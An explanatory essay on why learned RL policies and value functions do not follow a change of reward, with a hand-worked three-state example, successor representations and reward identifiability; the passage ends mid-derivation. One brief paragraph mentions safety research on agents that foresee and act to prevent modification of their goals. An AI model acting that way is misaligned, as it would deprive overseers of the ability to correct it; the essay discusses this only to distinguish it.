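# Why learned policies and value functions do not follow a change of reward

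## Policies, value functions, planning and what "amortised" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each state or action. Many agents do nearly all their computing during training and keep only a rule for acting or a set of estimates of how good each action is. Using this stored result takes little computation, but it is fitted to the reward function used in training. If a designer changes the reward function, the stored result stays the same, and the agent usually needs more training. Some animals, people and artificial agents adjust with much less training. Whether they can do so depends on what they store and what they compute afresh.

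### A decision problem and its values

An office worker going out for lunch can turn left to a bakery or right to a noodle stall that opens four days out of five. She rates a sandwich at 5, a bowl of noodles at 10, and both a closed stall and the walk at 0. The places are states, the turns and purchases are actions, and the ratings are the reward function. The transitions are the probabilities of reaching each next state, such as the 0.8 chance of finding the stall open. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a sandwich one step away counts as 4.5. Together these parts form a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning*.

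A policy, written π, is a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. "Always turn right" is a policy. The value function V gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The action value Q gives the same sum for an agent that first takes a particular action and follows the policy from then on. Values at neighbouring states have to agree with one another, and *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) presents the Bellman equation as this condition of self-consistency. In words, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In symbols:

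V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward function, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the whole expression in brackets is Q(s, a). At the office door, turning left has an action value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and turning right has an action value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2, so she should turn right.

The equation above applies to whatever policy the agent follows. For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over π. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this makes the equation nonlinear and that it generally has no closed-form solution, so algorithms approach the answer by repeated correction.

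### Where the reward goes during training

The lunch calculation used known probabilities and ratings. A model-free agent starts with neither and learns values or a policy directly from experience, without ever learning to predict the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) divides the field into value-based, policy-based and model-based methods, and the familiar model-free algorithms fall under the first two.

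Q-learning is the best-known value-based method. It keeps a number for each pair of state and action, and corrects that number after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that followed. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first bowl of noodles raises the entry for eating at the stall from 0 to 5 and leaves the entry for turning right at 0. On the next open day, turning right leads to a state whose best entry is now 5, so the entry for turning right rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The reward thus affects the entries for earlier actions one step at a time. Over many lunches, as α shrinks, the entries for the two turns settle at 4.5 and 7.2.

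Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A network with parameters θ outputs action probabilities. After the agent has acted for a while, the algorithm shifts θ in proportion to α · G · ∇ log π(a | s), where G is the discounted reward that followed the action and the gradient ∇ is the direction in θ that makes the action more likely. Actions followed by a lot of reward therefore become more probable. Actor-critic methods learn both a value function and a policy. The critic is a learned Q used to score actions, and the actor is a policy network that learns to output actions with high Q.

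All of these methods use the reward only to compute updates. Once trained, a Q-learning agent at the office door compares the action values 7.2 and 4.5 and turns right, and a policy network takes in the state and outputs a probability. Deleting the reward function at this point would not change any of their actions.

### Planning

A planner stores its reward function separately from its transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each decision, it predicts where several courses of action lead, adds up the rewards along each and picks the one with the highest total. If the worker's rating of noodles drops to 2, the same calculation as before gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 for turning right and 4.5 for turning left, so she turns left that day.

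In robotics, the common form of planning is model-predictive control. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes it as a search for the sequence of H actions with the lowest total cost, where cost is negative reward and each state must follow from the last according to the model. The controller carries out the first action, then searches again from the new state. This requires computation at every step and a model accurate enough that errors do not build up over the horizon H.

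Planners look ahead only a limited number of steps, and Amos describes a common way to account for what lies beyond that horizon, which is to add a value from a stored Q function at the end. When the reward changes, the planner scores the steps within the horizon with the new reward, but the stored Q function still reflects the old one.

An agent can have a model without being a planner in this sense. Murphy separates decision-time planning from background planning, in which the algorithm uses the model between decisions to improve a stored policy or value function. An agent that plans only in the background may have an excellent transition model and still choose its actions by looking them up in the stored policy or value function.

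### Amortisation

To amortise a cost is to spread it out. Statisticians borrowed the word for inference, the task of working out probable causes from observations. An example is judging how light or dark a surface is from the brightness that reaches the eye, when the illumination is also unknown. Solving each such problem from scratch is slow. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, proposed using the solutions of past problems to train a mapping from observations back to causes, then applying it to new problems. This spreads the computation used in training over the problems that follow. They tried it on a network of 120 linked variables, training on ten inference problems and testing on another. With little training, the learned mapping did worse than plain step-by-step sampling because the sampler kept rejecting its proposals. With more training, it reached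 good answers sooner.

People seem to do something similar. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrast amortised inference with "memoryless" algorithms, which treat every query as new. Their everyday example is a blotchy picture of a dalmatian, which most viewers cannot make out at first but recognise instantly once they have seen the dog. They also asked 146 people about the loyalty of officers in a military hierarchy. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the two were weakly correlated (r = 0.28). When the easier question came last, the correlation disappeared. Participants who saw the easier question first had apparently reused their answer to it, including any errors, when they answered the harder one.

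With neural networks, the savings can be very large. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) describes spending time at the outset to fit the network's weights, after which a new observation needs only a pass through the network. Amos timed a network of this kind trained on images of handwritten digits. It took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds, a speed-up he puts at roughly 25,000-fold.

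Amos also gives the general form of the problem, which is to find the y that minimises an objective f(y; x) repeatedly, for many different contexts x. An amortised method trains a mapping from x to y. A fully amortised mapping does not use f after training, while a semi-amortised one still evaluates f as it computes its answer, usually over several iterations. In reinforcement learning, x is the state, y is the action and f is the negative of the action value Q, so the reward enters through f. A policy network is then a fully amortised solution to the problem of finding the action with the highest Q in a given state.

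During training the state varies but the reward function stays fixed, so the mapping learns to respond to differences between states and has no input that specifies the reward function. Training can also vary the reward and give the network a description of it along with the state. The network can then respond to changes in reward, but only within the kinds of reward covered in training.

### The claim to be tested

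Since 2022 some AI safety researchers have used this vocabulary to distinguish two kinds of agent. A direct optimiser computes a response to each situation as it arises, as a planner does. An amortised optimiser learns a function from situations to responses and afterwards only evaluates it. These researchers classify Q-learning and policy gradients as amortised. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, while an amortised one depends on how well its learned function generalises to unfamiliar cases.

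A stronger claim followed in 2023, that a learned policy is specialised to its reward, so it shouldn't be expected to adapt immediately when the reward changes, and the agent would have to retrain from scratch. The reason given is that a policy or value function compresses a lot of information about rewards, transitions and later choices nonlinearly, so there is no simple way to replace the old reward with the new one.

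Part of this is clearly right. The value of turning right would still be 7.2 if the stall opened every day and served a dish rated 8, so we can't distinguish the two cases from that number alone. But "nonlinear" needs qualifying, because values are linear in the reward if the policy stays fixed. Doubling every rating, for example, doubles every value. Nonlinearity arises when a new reward changes which action is best, and again when a network's weights have to represent the result. Only experiments can show how much of the old training is then wasted and whether "from scratch" is close to true.

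In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues make a narrower version of the claim. They argue that an ordinary policy network cannot generalise to a new objective because it produces its action in one pass and receives the objective's gradient only during training. Their semi-amortised alternative starts from a provisional action distribution, gives the network that distribution and the current gradient, and repeats, five times per step in most of their experiments. They trained this optimiser on a simulated running robot with a model-free estimate of Q, then replaced that estimate with one computed using a learned transition model. The optimiser immediately matched the performance of an agent trained with the model-based estimate.

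This is good evidence that an optimiser that evaluates its objective can follow a change in it. It is weaker evidence about changes of reward, because the experiment replaced the estimator of Q but kept the task the same. If the designer changes the reward and nothing recalculates Q, the iterative optimiser will efficiently maximise the old Q. Each round also requires more computation, and Marino and colleagues found that the iterative optimiser exploits overestimates in Q more readily than a one-pass network does.

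A further reason for caution is that a large network may have learned something like search inside its stored mapping, in which case "amortised" describes how the network came about more than what it computes. Even so, any such search would score its options by a criterion fixed in training, unless it received the new reward as an input. Hunger is another reason for caution, because an animal that has eaten its fill stops looking for food without having to relearn its habits, and insects with very small brains do the same. In some proposed explanations, the animal stores more than a single value function, for example a separate one for each basic reward, or a table of expected future visits to each state (the successor representation).

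Most working systems combine learned components with planning. Programs for Go search a tree of moves, using a learned policy to suggest candidates and a learned value function to judge positions. Amos describes POPLIN, which trains a policy by imitation and then has it propose action sequences for a planner to refine, and guided policy search, which instead trains a policy on a planner's solutions. How such a hybrid responds to a change of reward depends on which component still reflects the old reward and how much that component influences the final action. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) extends the vocabulary to language models, treating a short correct answer from a well-trained model as amortised inference and long reasoning after the question is asked as un-amortised, though it acknowledges that this is an analogy to the technical term.

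### Given and discovered changes, and the word "resist"

An agent can learn of a change in reward in two ways. In a given change, it receives the new reward function directly, as when a colleague tells the worker that the stall has a new cook and she lowers her rating before leaving the office. In a discovered change, it has to experience the new reward first, as when she eats a bad bowl. A planner can use a given change immediately. A trained Q-learning agent cannot use it at all, because its table has nowhere to store the new reward function. It must collect the new reward itself, then make further visits until the correction reaches earlier choices.

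Comparing a planner that has been told about a change of reward with a learner that has to discover it would therefore exaggerate the planner's advantage. A planner that has not been told must also discover the change. If the bakery starts selling something the worker would rate at 20, and she always turns right, she will not learn of it however well she plans.

A stored policy "resists" a change of reward only in the sense that nothing in the agent passes the change on to its behaviour, just as a printed timetable stays the same when the train service changes. Researchers in AI safety also discuss agents that foresee a modification of their goals and act to prevent it. Such an agent would have to represent the change and prefer to avoid it, and a lookup table of outdated values does neither.

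## A three-state problem worked by hand

A problem with three states is small enough for a reader to follow every stored number when the reward changes. The agent starts each episode in state S, where it can turn left to state L or right to state R. Neither turn gives a reward. L has one exit, which gives a reward of 10. R has two exits, a and b, which give rewards of 5 and 0. Taking any exit ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

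The easiest way to find the values is to start at the exits and work backwards. An exit is worth what it pays, so L is worth 10 and R, which has a choice of exits, is worth 5. Both lie one step from S, which gives

Q(S, left) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(S, right) = 0.9 × max(5, 0) = 4.5

A fully trained agent therefore turns left, and would take exit a if it ever found itself at R.

Now suppose we make one of three changes to the original problem after training. Change 1 lowers the reward for the exit at L from 10 to 2. Change 2 raises the reward for exit b from 0 to 20. Change 3 keeps the rewards the same but swaps the destinations, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. After any of these changes, the agent should turn right.

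### Change 1: the exit at L falls to 2

Turning left is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A Q-learning agent that has to discover this starts with its old table of action values. Suppose the agent is greedy (it always takes the action with the highest stored value), has a learning rate of 0.5, and in each episode updates its entry for S and then its entry for L.

| Episode | Turn taken at S | Q(S, left) afterwards | Q(L, exit) afterwards |
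|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | left | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | left | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | left | 7.2 | 4 |
| 3 | left | 5.4 | 3 |
| 4 | left | 4.05 | 2.5 |
| 5 | right | 4.05 | 2.5 |

In the first episode, the agent moves from S to L and compares its entry for turning left, 9, with 0.9 times its best entry at L, which is still 10. Both equal 9, so the entry for turning left doesn't change. The agent then takes the exit, receives 2 instead of 10, and lowers the entry for the exit to 6. In the second episode, 0.9 times the best entry at L is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent moves the entry for turning left halfway from 9 to 5.4, which is 7.2. After the fourth episode, that entry is 4.05, below the 4.5 for turning right, so the agent turns right in the fifth.

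The delay occurs because Q-learning is a temporal-difference learning method, which means it corrects each prediction using the prediction at the next state. The update at S uses the stored value of L in place of the reward that will eventually follow, so it can't reflect a new reward until an earlier visit has corrected L. In a longer problem, the same delay occurs at each state along the path. With a learning rate of 1, each update replaces the old entry completely. If there were also three corridor states between S and L, the first episode would correct L, the second would correct the corridor state next to it, and the entry for turning left at S would change only in the fifth.

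The number of episodes this takes depends on the learning rate, the order of updates, and how many steps of reward each update uses. In the original problem, the agent turns right in the third episode with a learning rate of 1 and in the twenty-second with a rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.5, updating L before S saves one episode. Some algorithms add up the rewards from several actual steps before using a stored value. A two-step version would use the 2 received at L to correct S directly. Its entries for turning left would go from 9 to 5.4 to 3.6, and the agent would turn right in the third episode.

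None of these adjustments helps if the agent never travels from S to L after the change. Suppose someone repeatedly places it at L and lets it take the exit, and only then returns it to S. The entry for the exit falls to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and eventually to 2. The entry for turning left stays at 9 because no update changes it, so the agent still turns left when it is back at S. *Q-Learning* assumes a learning rate of zero for every state-action pair except the one just sampled, which leaves all other values unchanged.

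Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated the same situation in a small maze. Their agent wandered at random, then received a reward several times at one location without walking there, and finally had to find its way there from the start. An agent with ordinary learned values had learned nothing about the route, even with one step of lookahead. Russek and colleagues call this kind of failure categorical. None of the wide range of parameter settings they tried let an algorithm pass a test it had failed.

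The agent can get around this by replaying old experiences from memory between episodes. If it has stored the fact that turning left led to L with no reward, it can apply the usual update to that memory. Once the entry for the exit is down to 2, two replays lower the entry for turning left from 9 to 5.4 and then to 3.6, which is low enough. But the agent has to replay the right memories, and enough of them. Replaying an old memory of the exit giving a reward of 10 would raise the exit's entry from 2 back to 6. In simulations by Russek and colleagues, a value learner with too little replay failed every test that it passed with more replay.

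An agent that stores only a policy has no entry to correct. If its policy is "left at S, exit a at R" with certainty, the policy-gradient rule never changes it, because the agent never tries the alternative. A policy that turns left with probability 0.99 does change, but slowly. If the network has a single adjustable parameter, which sets the odds of turning left, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in value between the two turns, where p is the probability of turning left. This is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so a policy that learned the old problem better takes longer to change.

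### The successor representation

A different choice of what to store removes most of the delay. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, starting from the idea that two states should have similar representations if similar states follow them. For a given policy π, it is a table M with a row and a column for every state:

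M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The expression 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. Each entry is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π, with later visits discounted more. The starting state counts as a visit at time 0.

The table follows from the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and let r be the list of expected immediate rewards, one per state. The equation then reads V = r + γPV. Collecting the V terms on one side and solving gives

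V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = M r

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, whose successive terms describe where the agent will be after no steps, one step, two steps and so on. In the three-state problem the sum stops after γP, because every episode ends at the second action. The trained agent's table is:

| Starting state | Visits to S | Visits to L | Visits to R |
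|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rewards are 0 at S, 10 at L and 5 at R, so the value of S under the old policy is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 9, as before. When the reward at L falls to 2, the agent changes one number in the list of rewards, and the same multiplication gives 1.8. M does not have to change, because the agent's route is the same.

To choose between left and right, the agent needs a score for each turn. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives a version of the table with a separate row for each action in each state. Russek and colleagues also use separate columns for actions, which suits a problem where the exits of one state pay different amounts. Leaving out the columns for the turns, which pay nothing, the two rows for S are:

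| Turn at S | Exit at L | Exit a at R | Exit b at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

With exit rewards of 2, 5 and 0, turning left has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and turning right has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent told about Change 1 turns right in its next episode.

Much of that speed comes from telling the agent the new reward. If it has to discover the reward itself, and adjusts its list of rewards at the same rate of 0.5, its estimate for the exit at L goes from 10 to 6 to 4. Left then scores 5.4 after one episode and 3.6 after two, so the agent turns right in the third episode, while the Q-learner does so in the fifth. The difference is larger when both agents are placed only at L. After two visits there, the agent with the successor table will turn right, but the Q-learner will still turn left however many visits it makes. In the maze simulated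 by Russek and colleagues, an agent with a successor table likewise found the shortest path on its first attempt.

An agent can learn the table without learning one-step transition probabilities. After each step from s to s′, it moves the row for s towards γ times the row for s′, with 1 added in the column for s. This is temporal-difference learning with visits in place of rewards. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the table as a compilation of the transition matrix and recommends it for tasks that share transitions but differ in rewards. The agent amortises the computation of future visits by doing it in advance, and sums over rewards only when it chooses an action.

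Storing the visit counts for a problem with n states takes n² entries, so a grid of 100 by 100 squares needs 100 million of them, compared with 10,000 for a table of state values. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing one value function for each basic type of reward, such as food and water. It reports similar performance with much less memory, though only for new rewards that are weighted sums of those types. Successor features, described later, replace the visit counts with a smaller set of learned quantities.

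The table can also lead to the wrong choice after Change 1 if the agent faces a decision before S. Suppose there is an earlier state D, where the agent can either go on to S or leave for a reward of 3. After the change, the best plan is to go on to S, turn right and take exit a, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05 from D. But the row for going on to S still reflects the old policy of turning left there, so it gives a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. The agent therefore leaves for 3, even though it would have chosen correctly at S itself. The multiplication gives the exact value of the old policy, but that value is a poor guide wherever the agent will behave differently later on.

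### Change 2: exit b rises to 20

The same weakness decides the outcome when exit b rises to 20. Suppose the agent has been told. It enters 20 in its list of rewards and computes the score for turning right:

0.9 × 5 + 0 × 20 = 4.5

The scores have not changed, because the old policy never took exit b, so the entry for future visits to it is 0. Turning left still scores 9, so the agent turns left. A planner with a transition model compares both exits and computes a score of 0.9 × max(5, 20) = 18 for turning right.

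The same agent would choose correctly if it started at R, where it would compare the two exits directly, 20 against 5, and take b. But its score for going to R does not reflect the choice it would now make there. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) states the general point that a new reward function also changes the optimal policy, and the successor table alone does not readily determine how. Murphy likewise counts the table's dependence on a given policy as one of its two main limitations, the other being that it assumes a finite set of separate states.

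The effect on the agent depends on how far the reward at exit b rises. If it rises to 5 or less, exit a is still at least as good, and the table gives the correct value for turning right. Between 5 and 10, the table undervalues turning right, but left is still the better turn, so the agent loses nothing. Above 10, the agent still turns left when it should turn right, and at 20 it loses 9 units of value in every episode. The value of the best policy is the maximum over a set of linear functions of the reward, one for each policy, and the agent has stored only one of them.

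Dayan described an earlier form of this problem in *Navigating through Temporal Difference*. An agent on a grid with a barrier learned to predict its future visits to each square. While it wandered without reward, the predictions formed a smooth hump around its position, flattened where the barrier blocked it. After 2,000 rounds of learning with reward, the agent reached the goal almost optimally, and its predictions for squares off the path were falling towards 0. Dayan called this "a severe limitation" because information about the layout disappeared as the policy improved.

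That suggests keeping a table learned while the agent acts at random. Such an agent goes through exits a and b equally often, so its row for turning right contains 0.45 for each. After Change 2, right scores 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 20 = 11.25 and left scores 9, so an agent choosing by these scores turns right. But if the reward at exit b had risen only to 14, right would have scored 8.55 and the agent would have turned left, although right was truly worth 12.6. A random policy takes bad actions as well as good ones, so the table gives too low a value to any state where only one of several actions is worth taking.

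Russek and colleagues tested for this failure with a maze task they called policy revaluation. Their agent first made many trips to one reward. It then experienced a larger reward in a corner that its learned routes avoided, but on its next trip it went to the smaller one. Recomputing the table from a one-step model didn't help, because the agent used the formula (I − γP)⁻¹ with a P that still contained its old choices. The agent succeeded when it was allowed 10,000 replays of stored transitions, updating each row as if it would next take the best action under the new rewards. In the three-state problem, one replay of the right turn at a learning rate of 0.5 is enough, because it moves half of the 0.9 from exit a to exit b, giving the right turn a score of 11.25.

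All of this assumes that the agent has been told that exit b now gives a reward of 20. Discovering the change is harder. A greedy Q-learner turns left and receives 10, which matches its table, so it never visits R. Even if it were placed at R, it would take exit a, whose entry is 5, and leave the entry for exit b at 0. A greedy planner with an outdated list of rewards would not discover the change either.

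The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time. If the Q-learner acts at random in one decision out of ten, it turns right in one episode out of 20 and then takes exit b one time in 20, so it tries the combination about once in 400 episodes. The first success raises the entry for exit b to 10. The agent then needs two more random right turns, about 40 episodes, before the entry for turning right passes 9, provided it takes exit b each time. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) reports experiments in which Q-learning agents kept returning to the old reward location for many episodes after the reward had moved, which made them much less likely to find the new one. Agents with a successor table changed their policies within a few episodes. Part of their advantage was that they searched sooner, which is a different benefit from computing the right answer once the reward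 is known.

### Change 3: left and right swap destinations

The last change keeps every reward the same, but turning left now leads to R and turning right leads to L. The best plan is now to turn right and collect 10, which is worth 9 from S, while turning left is worth 4.5.

The stored policy fails, and so does the table of action values, because its two entries for S are now reversed. The successor table also fails, since its row for turning left still predicts a visit to L. Even if told of the swap, an agent with a successor table can use that information only by recomputing the affected rows from a transition model. A planner's transition model is also wrong until something corrects it, but the correction only requires changing the two predicted destinations. The planner then computes a value of 9 for turning right. The values stored for L and R remain correct in every agent, because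 the swap changed only where the turns from S lead.

If the agents have to discover the swap, the greedy Q-learner never switches to turning right. It turns left, arrives at R and lowers its entry for turning left from 9 to 6.75. The next episodes lower it to 5.63, 5.06 and 4.78, each time halfway to 4.5. The entry for turning right is still 4.5, as it was before the swap. Since the entry for left never falls below that, the agent keeps turning left, although every episode gives it evidence of the change. Its entry for left becomes accurate, but its entry for right stays out of date because only a right turn could correct it.

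The successor table produces exactly the same sequence, so it has no advantage over stored action values when the transitions change. After one left turn, at a rate of 0.5, half of the predicted visit to L has moved to R, and the score is 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 6.75. Even the planner may get stuck. If it overwrites its prediction for turning left after the first surprise, it expects to reach R whichever way it turns and scores both turns at 4.5. It won't find L until it breaks the tie by turning right. If its model instead blends in new observations at a rate of 0.5, the score for left falls towards 4.5 but stays above it, so the planner keeps turning left, as the Q-learner does.

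Russek and colleagues ran the corresponding maze simulation with a barrier across a learned route. Their agent bumped into the barrier several times from the square next to it, which corrected that square's row but not the rows for squares further back. If returned to the start, it would have walked to the barrier again. An agent that recomputed its table from an updated one-step model took the detour at once. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes the key prediction of the standard successor representation as success after a change of reward and failure after a change of transitions. This prediction later proved only partly true of people. The paper also proposes a modified learning rule that tracks how the errors in different entries vary together, so an observation at one state can correct rows for states the agent has not revisited.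 In simulation, this rule produced partial adaptation without replay.

The table below covers each of the four stored objects under each of the three changes. Entries under "given" show the agent's next choice at S. Under "discovered", the agent starts every episode at S, acts greedily and learns at a rate of 0.5, with no replay. The successor table and the transition model each come with a list of rewards, and the policy is the one that always turns left. The best choice is "right" in every case.

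| Stored object | Change 1: exit at L falls to 2 | Change 2: exit b rises to 20 | Change 3: destinations swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Given: left. Discovered: left for good. | Given: left. Discovered: left for good. |
| Action values (Q) | Given: left. Discovered: right from the fifth episode. | Given: left. Discovered: left for good. | Given: left. Discovered: left for good. |
| Successor table | Given: right. Discovered: right from the third episode. | Given: left. Discovered: left for good. | Given: left. Discovered: left for good. |
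| Transition model, used for planning | Given: right. Discovered: right from the third episode. | Given: right. Discovered: left for good. | Given: right. Discovered: a tie after one left turn if the model overwrites its prediction, otherwise left for good. |

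## What a policy and a value function keep of the reward, and what they discard

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 squares, with 4 possible moves from each. A full transition table needs a probability for every combination of square, move and next square, which makes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 numbers. A policy and a value function each need far fewer.

| Object | One entry for each | Size |
|---|---|---|
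| Transition table | state, action and next state | 40,000 numbers |
| Successor table for one policy | starting state and later state | 10,000 numbers |
| Reward function | state and action | 400 numbers |
| Action values (Q) | state and action | 400 numbers |
| Deterministic policy | state | 200 bits |

The policy needs 2 bits per square to record one of 4 moves, or 200 bits in total. At 32 bits per number, Q takes 12,800 bits, 64 times as many. If each move from a given square always leads to the same next square, a list of 400 next squares can replace the 40,000 probabilities. Giving the successor table a separate row for each action increases it to 40,000 entries.

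The 2023 claim was that a policy or value function compresses information about rewards, transitions and later choices. Q need not compress the reward, since both consist of 400 numbers, but it does not keep the transition table. A deterministic policy loses most of the information about the reward. There are only 4¹⁰⁰ such policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and infinitely many reward functions, so many reward functions must share each policy.

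### Recovering the reward from action values

Anyone who knows the transitions can get the reward back from the optimal Q by rearranging the Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In the three-state problem, Q(S, left) is 9 and the highest action value at L is 10, so the reward for turning left is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Someone who wrongly believed that turning left leads to R, where the highest action value is 5, would calculate a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The action values are equally consistent with both combinations of reward and destination.

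*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, with known transitions, Q determines the expected reward of each action in each state. This holds for both the optimal Q and the Q of any given policy. If the reward depends only on the state and action, Q therefore identifies it. If the reward also depends on the next state, different rewards can have the same average. Suppose the office worker gets a reward on reaching the noodle stall, 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. If the stall is open four days out of five, the average is 8. Rewards of 5 for an open stall and 20 for a closed one also average 8, so Q is the same in both cases.

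That ambiguity does no harm as long as the stall keeps the same schedule. If it starts opening only every other day, the averages become 5 and 12.5. Skalse and colleagues show that once an action's transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old Q perfectly can assign that action any expected reward at all.

A table of state values V has only 100 entries. It determines the reward if the reward depends on the state alone and the policy is known. Otherwise, it gives only the average reward of the actions the policy takes.

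So a model-free agent with an accurate Q could recover its old reward, but only with the transition table, which it would also need to compute a Q for the new reward. An agent with that table could plan with it directly. In the tabular case, the obstacle is therefore the missing transitions, and the nonlinearity of the mapping from reward to Q matters less than the 2023 claim suggests.

With a neural network, errors in Q also make the reward hard to recover in practice. The formula subtracts one large number from another, so an error of up to ε in Q can become an error of up to (1 + γ)ε in the reward. With γ = 0.99, rewards near 1 and values near 100, a 1 per cent error in Q can put the recovered reward off by almost 2, more than the reward itself.

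### Recovering the reward from a policy

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Take a reward that depends only on the state, and let P₁ be the transition matrix under the policy and Pₐ the matrix for some alternative action in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the steps. The policy is optimal exactly when no alternative leads to next states of higher value. The reward of the present state drops out of this comparison because it is the same for every action, which leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r gives

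(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative a

With the transitions fixed, the condition for a policy to be optimal is a list of linear inequalities in the reward. The grid has 100 squares with 3 alternative actions in each, which gives 300 inequalities, and the policy is optimal for every reward that satisfies them all. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell call the existence of this large set of rewards "degeneracy". They suggest choosing a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

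In the three-state problem, the trained policy turns left at S and would take exit a at R. If the turns give no reward, this policy is optimal whenever the reward at L's exit is at least as large as the reward at exit a, which in turn is at least as large as the reward at exit b. The policy keeps only this ordering and discards the amounts, so it is optimal both for rewards of 10, 5 and 0 at L's exit, exit a and exit b, and for rewards of 1,000, 1 and 0.

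If turns can also give reward, many more reward functions make the same actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues show how to construct them. The value of each state can be any number. The reward for each optimal action, plus the discounted value of the next state, must equal the value chosen for the present state. The reward for every other action can be anything below the level that would make that action equally good. Skalse and colleagues prove that this construction gives all the reward functions that make the same actions optimal, and no others.

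For example, we could set the values of S, L and R to 1, 100 and −3. The reward is then 100 for the exit at L and −3 for exit a, and it can be −10 for exit b. The reward for turning left must be 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, and the reward for turning right can be anything below 3.7, say 3. Turning left is still better despite its much lower immediate reward, because its value is 1 and the value of turning right is 0.3. On the grid, we can use this recipe to choose 100 state values freely and set another 300 rewards to anything below a ceiling, so all 400 rewards can vary.

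A Boltzmann policy keeps far more, because it chooses actions at random with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 0.2, the odds of turning left in the three-state problem are e^(0.2 × 4.5), or about 2.46 to 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 0.2 recovers 4.5, the difference between the two action values. The policy still discards the overall level of the action values, since values of 109 and 104.5 would give the same odds. On the grid, it preserves 3 differences per square, or 300 numbers in total, compared with the 400 in Q.

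Skalse and colleagues prove that the lost part of the reward corresponds to potential-based shaping, a reward change described below, and the averaging over next states already mentioned. The same holds for policies trained with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing behaviour for the same reward under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, helps to identify the reward. Both methods require behaviour from an agent that has optimised the reward in the second setting, so they are of little help to someone who has only one trained network.

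### Where the nonlinearity lies

Values are linear in the reward only while the policy stays fixed. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that makes and sells goods on a stable production line while prices vary. The revenue from any fixed production plan is a weighted sum of the prices, but choosing the best plan for those prices introduces a nonlinearity. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly write the optimal action value as a maximum over policies.

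We can see this in the three-state problem by letting x be the reward at L and keeping the other rewards fixed. The optimal value of S is

V(S) = 0.9 max(x, 5)

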